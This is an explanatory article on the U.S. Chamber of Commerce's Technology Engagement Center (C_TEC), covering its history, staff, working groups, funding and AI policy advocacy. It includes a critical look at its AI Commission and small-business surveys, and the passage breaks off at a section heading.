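# The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Technology Engagement Center and its role in AI policy

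## What is the Technology Engagement Center, and why did the Chamber create it?

The Chamber Technology Engagement Center, or C_TEC, is the technology policy unit of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The Chamber is a private business association, not part of the government. Founded in 1912 and based in Washington, D.C., it lobbies for companies in Congress, federal agencies and the states. It had revenue of about $165 million in 2015, according to *U.S. Chamber names new Chief of Staff* (Williams, 2015). In January 2018, the American Journal of Transportation's *Business Lobby Risks Clash With Trump on Trade, Immigration* placed it among the highest-spending lobbies in the capital.

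The number of businesses the Chamber represents depends on how they are counted. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber, Greater Pittsburgh Chamber of Commerce Showcase Data-Driven Innovation* (2017), a press release, puts the number at more than 3 million. Jonathan Krim of The Wall Street Journal, in an article excerpted by MacDailyNews (2014), put the membership at more than 300,000 and added that the Chamber does not disclose its members. The larger number presumably includes firms that belong to the state and local chambers and industry associations under the Chamber's umbrella.

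C_TEC's members include technology companies such as the chipmaker Qualcomm, but it speaks in the Chamber's name, and the Chamber must also satisfy retailers, manufacturers and telephone companies. C_TEC therefore has less freedom than an independent association of internet companies, which can take any position its members agree on. Tim Day, who ran the center in its early years, acknowledged this in a 2018 magazine profile by Ota, *Chamber's Liaison to Silicon Valley Battles 'Techlash'*. "We're never going to be 100 percent with the tech sector," he said. He described his job as making sure that the sector's views were "at least considered".

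### The 2014 launch

The center began as the Center for Advanced Technology and Innovation (CATI), which the Chamber announced in early April 2014, with offices in Washington and Silicon Valley. David Chavern, the Chamber's second-in-command, gave up his post as chief operating officer to lead it. The Chamber's stated purpose was "to better meet the needs of its tech members around the country" (Williams, 2014, *Chavern to lead tech outreach program*).

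Chavern gave a larger reason in a statement to The Hill, which printed it in *Veteran Washington trade groups seek new blood in Silicon Valley*. He argued that technology was no longer a niche industry but "a platform on which our entire economy now rests," so the Chamber had to speak for both the people who make technology and those who depend on it. He expected the center to expand the Chamber's work on immigration, tax reform, trade and infrastructure. These issues mattered to technology companies but also to other businesses, and a general business lobby could take them up without choosing between industries.

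John Graham, then head of the American Society of Association Executives, which represents trade associations, gave a simpler explanation. "They're looking for members," he told The Hill, particularly start-ups and venture capitalists outside the East Coast. Chavern hardly disputed this. He told Krim that he was especially focused on recruiting small and midsize technology firms, venture capitalists and other investors, and that he hoped the Chamber's support for low taxes and minimal regulation would appeal to them. The search for members was consistent with the argument about the platform. If technology had become the base of the whole economy, a group that claimed to represent that economy needed technology companies as members.

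CATI opened its San Francisco office, the Chamber's first outside the Washington area, in July 2014. Its first official event was a screening of *Underwater Dreams*, a documentary about four teenage sons of Mexican immigrants who compete against MIT engineers in a robotics contest. Associations Now's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce Heads West To Help Silicon Valley Back East*, citing the San Francisco Chronicle, reported Chavern's pitch to local companies. He said he was "not running away from the establishment thing" and that the Chamber could offer some 500 lobbyists and lawyers in the capital, which a technology trade group could not.

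### Apple, SOPA and the distrust in Silicon Valley

Chavern was selling to an industry that had recent reasons to avoid the Chamber. On October 5, 2009, Apple resigned from the Chamber "effective immediately" because the Chamber opposed federal limits on greenhouse gases. Elmer-DeWitt's *Apple quits Chamber of Commerce* (2009) reported that Catherine Novelli, Apple's vice president for government affairs, wrote to the Chamber's president, Thomas Donohue, that it was "frustrating to find the Chamber at odds with us in this effort". According to Roll Call's *Apple Leaves U.S. Chamber Over Climate Change Spat* (2009), Apple was the fourth company to quit over climate policy, after three large utilities had left within three weeks.

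The second quarrel more directly affected internet companies' business. In 2011 the Chamber backed two anti-piracy bills, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act in the Senate. They would have let the attorney general seek court orders requiring online advertisers and payment processors to stop doing business with foreign websites that offered pirated or counterfeit goods. Internet companies feared the bills would expose them to new liabilities. Yahoo left the Chamber that October, largely over the Senate bill, according to the Benton Institute's *Google mulls divorcing Chamber of Commerce*, and Google was considering leaving too, annoyed at paying dues to an organization that lobbied against it. Advanced Television's *SOPA sparks backlash from Facebook, Google* (2011) reported that the Consumer Electronics Association, which represented 2,200 firms, also warned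 it might leave. Both bills failed in 2012 after the technology industry fought them.

The Chamber's Global Intellectual Property Center helped lead the coalition of content creators and trademark owners behind the bills, as the Benton Institute's *Chamber Holds Out Fig Leaf To SOPA Critics* recorded. When CATI opened, the Chamber therefore already had a unit whose best-known campaign had been against the companies CATI hoped to recruit, and nothing in CATI's design prevented another such campaign.

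Some in Silicon Valley immediately doubted that the Chamber would be useful to them. Carl Bass, chief executive of the software maker Autodesk, told Krim, "I don't really think we need them here." Associations Now, citing the Washington Post, quoted an anonymous technology lobbyist who complained that the Chamber had either opposed Silicon Valley on the issues that mattered most to it or been unable to take a position. If a group could not argue for something specific, the lobbyist asked, "what value is that to an industry or a company?"

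Net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should not favor some traffic over other traffic, was one issue on which the Chamber was silent at the time. In January 2017, Donohue (2017) used his *State of American Business 2017 Address* to list the federal net neutrality rules among the "excessive regulations" he wanted gone. The Federal Communications Commission voted 3–2 to repeal them that December. The Chamber backed the repeal, while Google and Facebook attacked it. The Chamber's choice to side with the internet service providers supports the lobbyist's account.

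Chavern did win the support of the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, whose members included Google, Facebook and Yahoo. Its chief executive said the two groups had found several points of agreement. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, predicted to The Hill that newer companies such as Uber, Airbnb and Dropbox would warm to established Washington groups like the Chamber once regulators abroad started "hammering" the companies.

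### Three heads and a change of name

In January 2015, Chavern said he was leaving to look for a job in the technology sector. His last day was March 2, eleven months after the launch. By then the trade press had stopped using the language of platforms, and *Chavern to exit U.S. Chamber to pursue tech job* (Williams, 2015) described CATI's mission simply as recruiting members from a sector that the Chamber had struggled to attract.

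Amanda Eversole, who had worked at the Chamber for twelve years, took over. She stepped down as the Chamber's chief of staff in 2015 to give CATI more time, but remained senior vice president of its Center for Capital Markets Competitiveness. *U.S. Chamber's tech outreach effort finds new advocate* (Williams, 2015) still described the task as attracting an industry that had not always agreed with the Chamber. Eversole's official biography, the Family Online Safety Institute's *Amanda Engstrom Eversole*, put more weight on policy, saying she was to "expand engagement with high-tech industries" on regulation and international questions. It also credits her with having led the Chamber's global efforts against counterfeiting and piracy, an awkward credential in San Francisco after SOPA, but gives no dates for that work.

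Eversole hired Tim Day as CATI's vice president in 2016 and left the Chamber the same year. ExecutiveBiz's *Tim Day Joins US Chamber of Commerce* reported his appointment. Day had been an aide to Republican House members from Ohio, then a Washington lobbyist for NCR, which makes cash machines and software, and for its data-analysis spinoff, Teradata. He went on to lead the center as senior vice president, the title Jordan Crenshaw now holds.

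The center changed its name during this handover, between September 2016 and January 13, 2017. In September, the public calendar of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2016) still listed CATI as the sponsor of TecNation 2016, the Chamber's technology policy forum, where FTC Commissioner McSweeny was due to give the keynote. On January 13, Day (2017), writing on behalf of "the Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC)", published a post praising the new House's first technology bills. The Pittsburgh press release of March 31, 2017, also uses the new name.

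The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center* page lists posts and filings back to January 2017, but includes no announcement of the name change. The Financial Services Forum, which later employed Eversole, calls her a former president of the Chamber Technology Engagement Center. If she held that title at the time, the name changed before she left in 2016. This is weak evidence, though, because biographies often apply a new name to an old job.

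When the Chamber renamed the center, it also broadened its description of whom the center was for. In its mission statement, the current version of which dates from 2019 or later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says it set up C_TEC "to tell the story of technology's role in our economy" and to advocate "rational policy solutions" that bring growth, innovation and jobs. The Chamber offers start-ups its policy experience and its relationships at every level of government, so that they can focus on building their products. It also says that "Every company is a tech company" and describes C_TEC as a bridge between technology firms and the other sectors that use their products.

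This definition of the membership was based on Chavern's platform argument. By April 2017, the retailer Target and the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin were providing co-chairs for the center's working groups. The definition helps the Chamber because it lets C_TEC speak for technology even when Google and Facebook oppose its position.

### The "techlash"

In his January 2017 annual address, Donohue gave technology a few lines near the end, recommending the Chamber's "two distinct organizations", one for advancing technology and one for protecting intellectual property. A year later, technology had its own heading among the Chamber's priorities. In *State of American Business 2018*, Donohue (2018) named C_TEC as the unit helping businesses, workers and policymakers adapt to the new economy. He also warned of a growing backlash against the major technology companies and said this "techlash"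 must not end in "broad regulatory overreach that stifles innovation".

According to The Hill's *Chamber of Commerce president warns against growing ‘techlash’* (2018), the Chamber president gave the speech as Facebook, Google and Twitter faced criticism over Russian disinformation in the 2016 election. Google had also received a record European fine for anticompetitive search practices, and the fine had prompted calls for similar action in the United States.

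Day was responsible for carrying out the campaign. Ota describes him rallying Chamber members and outside allies around common themes, and his causes at the time suggest what those were. They included a House-passed bill to stop states and cities from regulating the design and performance of self-driving vehicles, and a push for quicker federal permits and fewer state and local rules to speed the building of fifth-generation (5G) wireless networks.

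The center was fighting regulation as well as recruiting members before 2018. In early 2017 it sent the Commerce Department comments warning against new rules for the internet of things, everyday devices with a network connection. The techlash changed its pitch to companies. In 2014 Chavern had offered them help in dealing with Washington when they could still mostly ignore it. Day could tell them that lawmakers and regulators were starting to look at them "with a very close microscope", and that he was not sure they were ready for it. Atkinson had expected regulators to drive technology companies towards the old lobbies, and Day was now making that case to the companies directly. But he was doing so from within a general business lobby. Darrell Issa, a California Republican who had worked with Day on legislation, told Ota that an organization as large as the Chamber would "tend to represent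 the status quo". Day answered that it listened to both the disrupters and the businesses they disrupted.

### The first signs of AI

AI came onto the center's agenda through discussion of self-driving cars. At TecNation 2016, before the center changed its name, a panel discussed AI and machine learning, and Hilary Cain of Toyota explained why self-driving vehicles needed them. Even if everyone in Washington gathered in a room to write down every situation a car might meet, Cain said, "we would still miss something" (Eno Center for Transportation, *Tech Leaders, Policymakers Convene at Chamber of Commerce*, 2016). AI was not yet a separate policy subject. When the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2017) named the co-chairs of C_TEC's three working groups the following April, the groups covered the internet of things, drones and autonomous vehicles.

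That changed in the autumn of 2017, when C_TEC presented a poll on AI that it had run with the survey firm Morning Consult. More than half of the respondents said they knew "not much" or "nothing at all" about AI, while 68% expected it to be at least somewhat common within five years. Respondents were also asked how involved government should be in regulating AI in fields such as health, finance and manufacturing. Depending on the field, 27% to 31% said somewhat involved, and another 21% to 29% said very involved.

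In its October 4 write-up of the poll, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2017) acknowledged that majorities favored some government role. It also warned that officials who misunderstand a technology are prone to over-regulate it, and called for more education about AI's benefits. The poll gives that warning little support. If the public's wish for regulation should be discounted because most people knew little about AI, their belief that AI would soon be common should be discounted too.

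Two weeks later, at TecNation 2017, C_TEC set out its plans for the coming year. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C_TEC Announces ‘New Economy Working Group’ to Advance a 21st Century Workforce* (2017) lists AI, drones, augmented reality and the internet of things among the subjects C_TEC's working groups would take up in 2018 "to ensure that policymakers do not impede technology and innovation". In July 2018 Day opened an AI summit at the Chamber's headquarters. BSA, the software industry's trade association, sponsored the event. The main guest, Michael Kratsios, then deputy assistant to the president for technology, spoke about research, the workforce and removing barriers to innovation, according to BSA's *AI Summit* (2018). By the time the Chamber wrote the current mission statement, AI had its own working group, one of six.

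## Who leads its AI work, and which companies stand behind it?

Jordan Crenshaw, a lawyer and privacy specialist, runs C_TEC's policy team as its senior vice president. Michael Richards managed AI policy under him until sometime in 2026. Jeff Tomkowitz, a senior director, signed the center's AI testimony in October 2026. Tom Quaadman, the executive who oversaw the center, left the Chamber in 2025.

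### The staff

Crenshaw's early career was largely in Virginia law and politics. According to his official U.S. Chamber of Commerce biography, *Jordan Crenshaw*, he worked for the leadership of the state Senate, the state attorney general and the National Right to Work Defense Foundation, which opposes compulsory union membership. At the law firm McGuireWoods, he helped with the exchange of evidence in civil suits, including some under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which lets individuals sue over unwanted calls. He led the Chamber's Telecommunications and E-Commerce Policy Committee before taking his role at C_TEC, where he also manages the privacy working group.

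Crenshaw was still a vice president in 2022, when he described his job in TheBridge's interview *Jordan Crenshaw*. He said lawmakers have too many subjects before them to learn how each business uses data, so they might pass a popular privacy law with "harsh enforcement" and lose benefits such as new medical cures. He thought associations often had to "stand in the gap" for innovators who found Washington hard to navigate. By December 2024 he was senior vice president.

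The Chamber hired Richards as a policy director in August 2021 (Hetrick, 2021, *U.S. Chamber adds to already-massive team with GOP hire*). He had been deputy chief of staff and legislative director to two Republican House members, Pete Olson of Texas and then Scott Franklin of Florida. Olson co-chaired the House AI Caucus, and Richards was his lead staffer for that work (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Michael Richards*). At C_TEC, Richards handled AI, facial recognition and the modernization of government computer systems, and he directed the AI working group.

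He also lobbied in at least one state. The Virginia Public Access Project (VPAP) record *Michael Richards* shows that in October 2024 he registered as a senior director to lobby in Virginia on AI legislation. When he registered again on December 8, 2025, he was an executive director, and his subjects also included privacy, data centers and technology in general, according to VPAP's *Michael Richards* (2025).

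That registration is the last firm evidence of Richards's employment. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed him as executive director on its website in May 2026, but had changed the entry to "former" by August. Around June 11 the Chamber posted an advertisement, *Senior Director, Chamber Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC)*, for someone to lead its work on AI, quantum computing and robotics. Richards therefore probably left in the late spring or early summer of 2026. The date is uncertain because the advertisement did not name the previous holder of the job, and online staff listings are often out of date.

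Tomkowitz is his likely successor, but the only evidence is that he used the advertised title when he signed testimony to the New York City Council, published on October 26 (Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*). In September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce still listed only Crenshaw and the "former" Richards as C_TEC's leadership.

According to the advertisement, the new senior director was to advise Crenshaw, work towards "a national risk-based AI framework", engage on state bills and develop policy on "physical AI", meaning AI in robots and other machines. Two years earlier, the Chamber had sought a director to lead C_TEC's privacy work and coordinate its contacts with states and cities (*Director, State and Local Policy*, 2024). That post also reported to the senior vice president, and the Chamber wanted candidates who could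 also work on AI. The center seems to divide its work by subject among a few specialists, who cover for one another where subjects overlap.

Quaadman was a finance specialist who had led the Chamber's work on the Dodd-Frank Act, the law that tightened financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Tom Quaadman* listed him as head of C_TEC, the Center for Capital Markets Competitiveness and the Global Innovation Policy Center, which promotes intellectual property rights. He therefore supervised both the unit that recruited technology companies and a unit that defended intellectual property rights, over which many of those companies had fought the Chamber in 2011.

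Thomas Quaadman no longer has a role at C_TEC. On June 16, 2025, the Investment Company Institute, the trade group for investment funds, announced that he had joined it as chief government affairs and public policy officer (ICI (2025)). U.S. Congress' *Thomas P. Quaadman* (2025), a witness biography from July 2025, confirms the move.

### The working groups and their members

Companies influence C_TEC mainly through its working groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce said in 2017 that in these groups "members guide the organization's policy focus areas". The groups meet regularly, hear from officials and plan how to reach their shared goals, according to the Chamber's *Our Mission*. The AI working group developed the Chamber's AI principles, and companies in the privacy group helped write a model bill that C_TEC gave to Congress in February 2019. When C_TEC's staff meet lawmakers, they often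 defend positions that member companies helped draft.

The Chamber sets limits on its members' influence. The AI group exists to educate the public and policymakers and to coordinate the industry's advocacy for "a favorable policy environment", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C_TEC Working Groups*. A company that wanted strict rules for AI would have trouble pursuing them there. The Chamber does not explain in these descriptions how a group settles disagreements, including whether members vote or staff decide.

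The AI working group dates from July 2019. Richards's undated biography lists more than 100 companies and trade associations in the group. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Announces Cognizant CEO as New Chair of AI Working Group* (2024) gives a figure of more than 160 companies from over 30 industries as of December. The group probably grew after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the exact growth is unclear because the biography has no date and its figure includes trade associations. The privacy group is larger, with nearly 300 companies and trade associations.

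The Chamber's descriptions of the groups do not list their members, and no full list appears to be public. The Chamber generally does not disclose its members, but it does announce the companies whose employees lead the groups or sit on C_TEC's advisory board.

| Date | Body | Companies named |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Internet of things group | Verizon, Target |
| April 2017 | Drone group | Measure, Lockheed Martin |
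| April 2017 | Autonomous vehicle group | Intel, Inrix, Allstate |
| August 2018 | Autonomous vehicle group | Intel, Embark, The Hartford, HERE Technologies |
| August 2018 | New economy group | Postmates, Expedia, Lyft |
| August 2018 | Drone group | Amazon, AirMap, State Farm, Exelon |
| August 2018 | Telecommunications and e-commerce committee | Verizon |
| July 2019 | AI group | Accenture, Splunk, Clarifai, IBM |
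| July 2019 | Advisory board | Intel |
| Undated, before Day left | Advisory board | AT&T |
| December 2024 | AI group | Cognizant |

The early working groups had leaders from companies that buy technology as well as companies that sell it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C_TEC Announces Co-Chairs Working Groups* (2017) named co-chairs from the retailer Target and the insurer Allstate. The Chamber's *C_TEC Announces New Working Group Co-Chairs* (2018) added co-chairs from the insurer State Farm and the electric utility Exelon, which shared the drone group with Amazon.

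The AI group's named leaders, by contrast, have come from companies that sell technology or advice about it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber's C_TEC Announces AI Working Group* (2019) lists the group's first leaders, who came from the AI developers IBM and Clarifai, the software company Splunk and the consulting firm Accenture. Ravi Kumar S., chief executive of the information technology services company Cognizant, became chair in December 2024. The group's members come from more than 30 industries, but none of its named leaders comes from a hospital, bank or retailer.

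Kumar's appointment also raised the rank of the group's leadership. The four people named in 2019 were policy and legal staff. Kumar is a chief executive and sits on the Chamber's board of directors, which governs the whole association. He said he would lead the group in "evangelizing the transformative potential of this technology" while ensuring responsible practices. His company had committed $1 billion to AI, so it stood to gain if policymakers and customers were persuaded of that potential. Cognizant (2025) still described him as chair of the Chamber's AI committee in August 2025.

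The table does not list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Any of them could still be an ordinary member, since the Chamber names only members that hold a post. Amazon, now a large AI developer, held its post in the drone group. Qualcomm is known as a member only because Ota identified it as one when describing Day's 2017 testimony to the House.

Even less is public about the advisory board. Intel's Marjorie Dickman joined it after leading the autonomous vehicle group, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Intel's Marjorie Dickman Join C_TEC's Advisory Board* (2019). Scott Sapperstein of AT&T joined after working on the telecommunications committee, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Announces AT&T’s Scott Sapperstein to join C_TEC's Advisory Board*. The board was still meeting in June 2025, when its guest was John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican who led the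 House's privacy working group, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *C_TEC Advisory Board Meeting* (2025). The Chamber does not explain in these notices what the board decides.

### AI makers and AI users

C_TEC's members include both companies that sell a technology and companies that depend on it, and the two groups can want different laws. In the 2017 net neutrality dispute, Google and Facebook said that repealing the federal rules would give AT&T, Comcast and Verizon too much freedom to deliver some content faster for a fee. The Chamber sided with the internet providers and argued that lighter regulation would encourage investment. Day told Ota that consumers would still be able "to access content on the internet". He said in the same interview that C_TEC would never be entirely with the technology sector.

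Among the providers, Verizon helped lead C_TEC's internet of things group in the year of the repeal and led its telecommunications committee by the next summer. The Chamber announced no C_TEC posts for Google or Facebook. Verizon's posts do not prove that it decided the Chamber's position. Donohue had already attacked the rules in January 2017, three months before C_TEC named Verizon as a co-chair, and the Chamber opposes most regulation of this kind.

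Liability could divide the members over AI in a similar way. Suppose an employer buys software to screen job applicants, and the software unlawfully rejects some of them. The employer, known in AI policy as the deployer, would prefer a law that made the developer liable for faults in the software. The developer would prefer one that made the employer liable, since the employer chose how to use it.

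No comparable public split over AI has come to light, and the Chamber's current position helps explain why. Tomkowitz objected to "overlapping liability structures" in the New York bills and opposed letting individuals sue. He asked instead for cooperation on compliance between government and "AI developers and users", treating the two groups as having the same interests. On liability they largely do, because developers and deployers both face less risk if fewer people can sue. The Chamber also does not have to say how they should divide the remaining risk.

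In 2018, California congressman Darrell Issa predicted something like this, telling Ota that the Chamber and Silicon Valley would agree on curbing regulation and lawsuits, but less easily on specialized questions such as intellectual property. AI raises such questions too, because developers train their models on text and images that often belong to other companies.

The Chamber's goal of a national AI framework could also expose the conflict. Members can oppose a city's bill together without agreeing on what should replace it, but a federal law that set duties according to risk would have to divide those duties between developers and deployers. C_TEC's mission statement allows it to stay out of such disputes, because it commits C_TEC to bringing technology providers and users together "where appropriate", on "core issues of mutual concern". A company that joined for help with a dispute against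 other members might get none, as the anonymous technology lobbyist complained in 2014.

### The money

C_TEC's spending and corporate funders are not public. The available lobbying records cover the Chamber as a whole. Hetrick reported that the Chamber spent more than $28.8 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2021 and employed about 80 lobbyists at any given time, but that total includes its lobbying on all subjects. Richards's registrations in Virginia also name the Chamber as his client, although he worked for C_TEC.

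The job advertisements contain the only financial figures specific to the center. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Senior Director, C_TEC* lists a salary of $134,475 to $173,000 for the senior director for AI, and the 2024 post in privacy and state policy paid up to $140,000. The advertisements don't show where the money comes from. The Chamber mentioned no fee when it announced the advisory board appointments, so it is unclear whether a seat costs more than ordinary membership.

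In June 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) announced a $100 million contribution, the largest in its history, from a long-time member who asked to remain anonymous. The money is for an initiative called the New Fight for Free Enterprise, which pays for public messaging, lawsuits against regulations and work with state and local partners to stop policies the Chamber considers anti-business. The donor did not allow the money to be used for election activity or general operating expenses. Some of this work could help C_TEC's campaigns against state AI laws, but the Chamber did not mention C_TEC in the announcement, and the gift should not count as funding for it.

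Google, the Chamber and the Chamber's Foundation launched a program to train 40,000 entrepreneurs in AI, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence*. This makes Google a partner in AI training, but doesn't establish that it is a member or funder of C_TEC.

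## How does it conduct the Chamber's AI advocacy?

C_TEC drafts legislation, brings companies and officials together, writes to lawmakers, lobbies in the states and commissions research. Its arguments on AI rely heavily on the report of a commission it set up in 2022 and on its annual survey of small businesses.

### Model legislation

C_TEC sometimes writes the bill it wants Congress to pass, most clearly on data privacy. After California passed a privacy law in 2018, the Chamber worried that other states would follow. That September, C_TEC compiled principles for a federal law. Axios' *Businesses push for national privacy rules* (2018) reported that Day acknowledged this was a defensive move, and described it as a rare case of the Chamber proposing regulation of its own members.

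The principles became a full bill in February 2019. The privacy working group led the drafting, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce said nearly 200 organizations took part. The bill would have required each business to publish a privacy policy and to tell people, on request, how it used and shared their data. Consumers could have told a business to stop sharing their information or to delete it, with exceptions for records such as criminal histories. The Federal Trade Commission could have fined businesses that broke these rules.

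Many of these duties came from the California law the Chamber was worried about. In its *Section by section summary* (2019), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce credits California for the provisions on transparency, data sharing and deletion, and Europe's General Data Protection Regulation for those on data security. But the bill would also have overridden state privacy laws, as the Association of Research Libraries noted, so similar federal rules would have replaced California's statute. "It's not every day that the Chamber asks for regulation," the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) wrote that month. It was willing to accept new duties for its members in return for a single national law.

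In February the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2019) also wrote to the leaders of a House consumer protection subcommittee that was holding a hearing on privacy. A June version of the bill, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Federal Consumer Privacy Act* (2019), is laid out like legislation, with a blank for the bill number. Congress did not pass it. Six years later, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) was still asking for a national privacy law in *Empowering Small Business*, but now recommended copying the approach that Virginia, Texas and Kentucky had adopted.

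### Meetings, letters and state lobbying

C_TEC hosts commissioners from the FTC and the Federal Communications Commission at the Chamber. The Chamber tells member companies that they can build relationships with these officials and hold "off the record" meetings. Some visits are public, like the keynote that FTC Commissioner McSweeny was due to give in 2016. Private meetings leave no public account of what a company asked for, so outsiders can't tell whether they changed anything. Opponents can, however, read and answer written comments to agencies, such as those C_TEC sent the Commerce Department about the internet of things.

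The center uses letters to put its material into the record of congressional hearings. In May 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) submitted the AI Commission's report for a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on rules for AI. C_TEC told the subcommittee's leaders, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, that "we commissioned" the group and that two of their former colleagues had led it.

C_TEC's staff also lobby in the states. Crenshaw registered in Virginia in October 2024 to lobby on AI legislation, the same month as Richards. Registrations show who planned to lobby and on what subject, but not which lawmakers they met. The center's written comments on state bills are more informative. In February 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) cited its small-business survey in comments on an Oklahoma privacy bill.

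### The AI Commission

The Chamber launched the AI Commission on January 18, 2022. TechTarget's *New U.S. Chamber of Commerce commission to promote AI* reported that the commission had 11 members, including experts with various technology backgrounds. The co-chairs were John Delaney, a former Democratic congressman from Maryland, and Mike Ferguson, a former Republican congressman from New Jersey.

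The Commission held five field hearings and heard 87 witnesses. According to a law firm's summary on JD Supra, the witnesses included company executives, government leaders, academics and researchers, and Commission members traveled across the United States and to London. The Commission also tried to gauge public opinion on AI regulation.

The Chamber paid for some of the publicity. Local television stations ran segments about the Commission with a label identifying the Chamber as the sponsor. Viewers who missed the label could have mistaken the segments for ordinary local reporting.

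The 120-page report came out on March 9, 2023. It said AI "offers great hope for increasing economic opportunity", but it also called for regulation. Its main recommendation was a risk-based framework, under which a program that screens job applicants, for example, might face stricter rules than one that sorts email. One of the report's five "pillars" for regulation was efficiency. As described by CDIA, the trade association for credit bureaus and other consumer data companies, this meant that policymakers should first work out whether existing laws already cover a use of AI, enforce those laws, and then concentrate on filling the gaps. The Chamber has since cited the report as an argument against "one-size-fits-all bans, pauses, or rules".

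The Chamber argues that the Commission deserves trust because it was bipartisan and listened to people outside business. In the Chamber's *AI Commission Report* (2023), Ferguson wrote that hearing many viewpoints was important for striking the right balance, and that he believed the Commission had struck it. He offered its principles as a starting point for further discussion.

The Commission's bipartisanship did not make it independent of business, however. Politicians from both parties can share the Chamber's view of regulation, and the two co-chairs were working for a body that C_TEC had commissioned. The conclusions also suited the sponsor, since a company facing many AI bills would welcome the advice that lawmakers start with existing laws. The Commission did accept that AI needs some regulation, which it might not have done if it were only repeating the wishes of the least regulated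 companies. But this is only modest evidence of independence, because the Chamber also accepted that in principle.

Some of the early praise for the Chamber's AI Commission report came from one of the commissioners, who summarized it favorably in the R Street Institute's *U.S. Chamber AI Commission Report Offers Constructive Path Forward* and promoted it in the Technology Liberation Front's *US Chamber AI Commission Launches* (2023). The report is useful evidence of what a group of experts acceptable to the Chamber could agree on, but C_TEC's letter to the Senate presented it as something closer to a neutral inquiry.

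### The small-business surveys

C_TEC has published a survey report called *Empowering Small Business* every year since 2022. It commissioned the pollster Teneo Research to produce the first and worked with Teneo on the next three. In online surveys of businesses with fewer than 250 employees, Teneo polled 1,100 in June and July 2024 and 3,870 between June 6 and 26, 2025. IPWatchdog's *U.S. Chamber Report* (2025) also reported the 2025 sample.

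| Edition | Use AI | Worry about the cost of differing state laws |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23% | 52% |
| 2024 | 40% | 51% |
| 2025 | 58% | 65% |
| 2026 | 66% | "six in ten" |

The rise in AI use is probably real, although the survey question seems to have changed. For the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2024), Teneo asked businesses which types of technology platform they used, and 40% chose AI tools. The 2025 figure of 58% appears to count every business that picked a chatbot, a coding tool or an image generator from a list of products. A similar list in 2024 gave 42%, so the new wording explains little of the increase.

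The respondents may not resemble small businesses in general. The Chamber's brief note on the 2025 survey's method doesn't mention a margin of error or weighting, which corrects a sample that has too many of one kind of business. In that survey, 37% of businesses said they used a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform. That seems very high for a group that includes restaurants, builders and farms, and it suggests that the online sample attracted owners who like technology.

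The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation (2026) surveyed businesses in May 2026 and found that 43% of those with two to nine employees and 59% of those with 100 to 249 used AI for work tasks. C_TEC's figure for all small businesses that year was higher, at 66%. The two surveys may have asked different questions, but a lawmaker who saw only C_TEC's number would think AI use was more widespread than the Foundation's results suggest.

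The Chamber has sometimes overstated its own results. In August 2025 it announced that a majority of businesses in all 50 states were "embracing" AI. But the map in its *2025 Empowering Small Business Report* shows AI use below 50% in ten states, with a low of 31% in West Virginia. The announcement is accurate only if "embracing" includes believing that AI will help in the future. The state figures are also imprecise. The sample of 3,870 businesses averages about 76 for each state and the District of Columbia, and even a perfectly random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 11 points.

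#### Jobs

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026) calls AI "a job growth engine". In that year's survey, 47% of small businesses said AI was creating jobs and 6% said it was allowing them to reduce headcount. *The Chamber’s Free Enterprise Opportunity Tour Rolls into Detroit* (2026) counts only permanent jobs, which 25% of businesses said AI was creating, so the 47% presumably includes temporary or contract work. Neither announcement gives the sample size or names the pollster, though the Chamber refers readers to the full report for its methodology.

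Neil Bradley, the Chamber's chief policy officer, said the "four-to-one advantage" of job creation over job reductions contradicted conventional wisdom. But the ratio counts businesses, not jobs. If four firms each hire one person because of AI and a fifth lays off ten, the ratio is still four to one, but there are six fewer jobs. The survey also leaves out businesses with 250 or more employees, which employ about half of private-sector workers, according to the Chamber's figures.

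C_TEC also compares the growth of businesses that use AI with the growth of those that don't. At an August 2026 roundtable with Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, Crenshaw said that more than 80% of the California small businesses using AI had grown their workforce the year before. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber, San Jose Chamber Host Representative Liccardo for Roundtable* (2026), he used the figure to argue for "regulatory certainty". The comparison can't show that AI caused the growth, because businesses that are already growing have more money and more reason to buy software.

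The growth figures are hard to reconcile with the Chamber's other main poll. In the 2025 survey, 82% of AI users said they had increased their workforce. Since AI users made up 58% of respondents, at least 48% of all the businesses surveyed must have added staff. But the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Key Findings* (2026), from its quarterly Small Business Index, reports that only 28% had added staff in the third quarter of 2025 and 17% a year later. For the Index, the pollster Ipsos interviews 750 owners and operators and weights the answers to match the small-business population (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026). The Index also uses online panels and defines a small business a little differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. C_TEC's respondents were probably growing much faster than most small businesses.

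#### The cost of regulation

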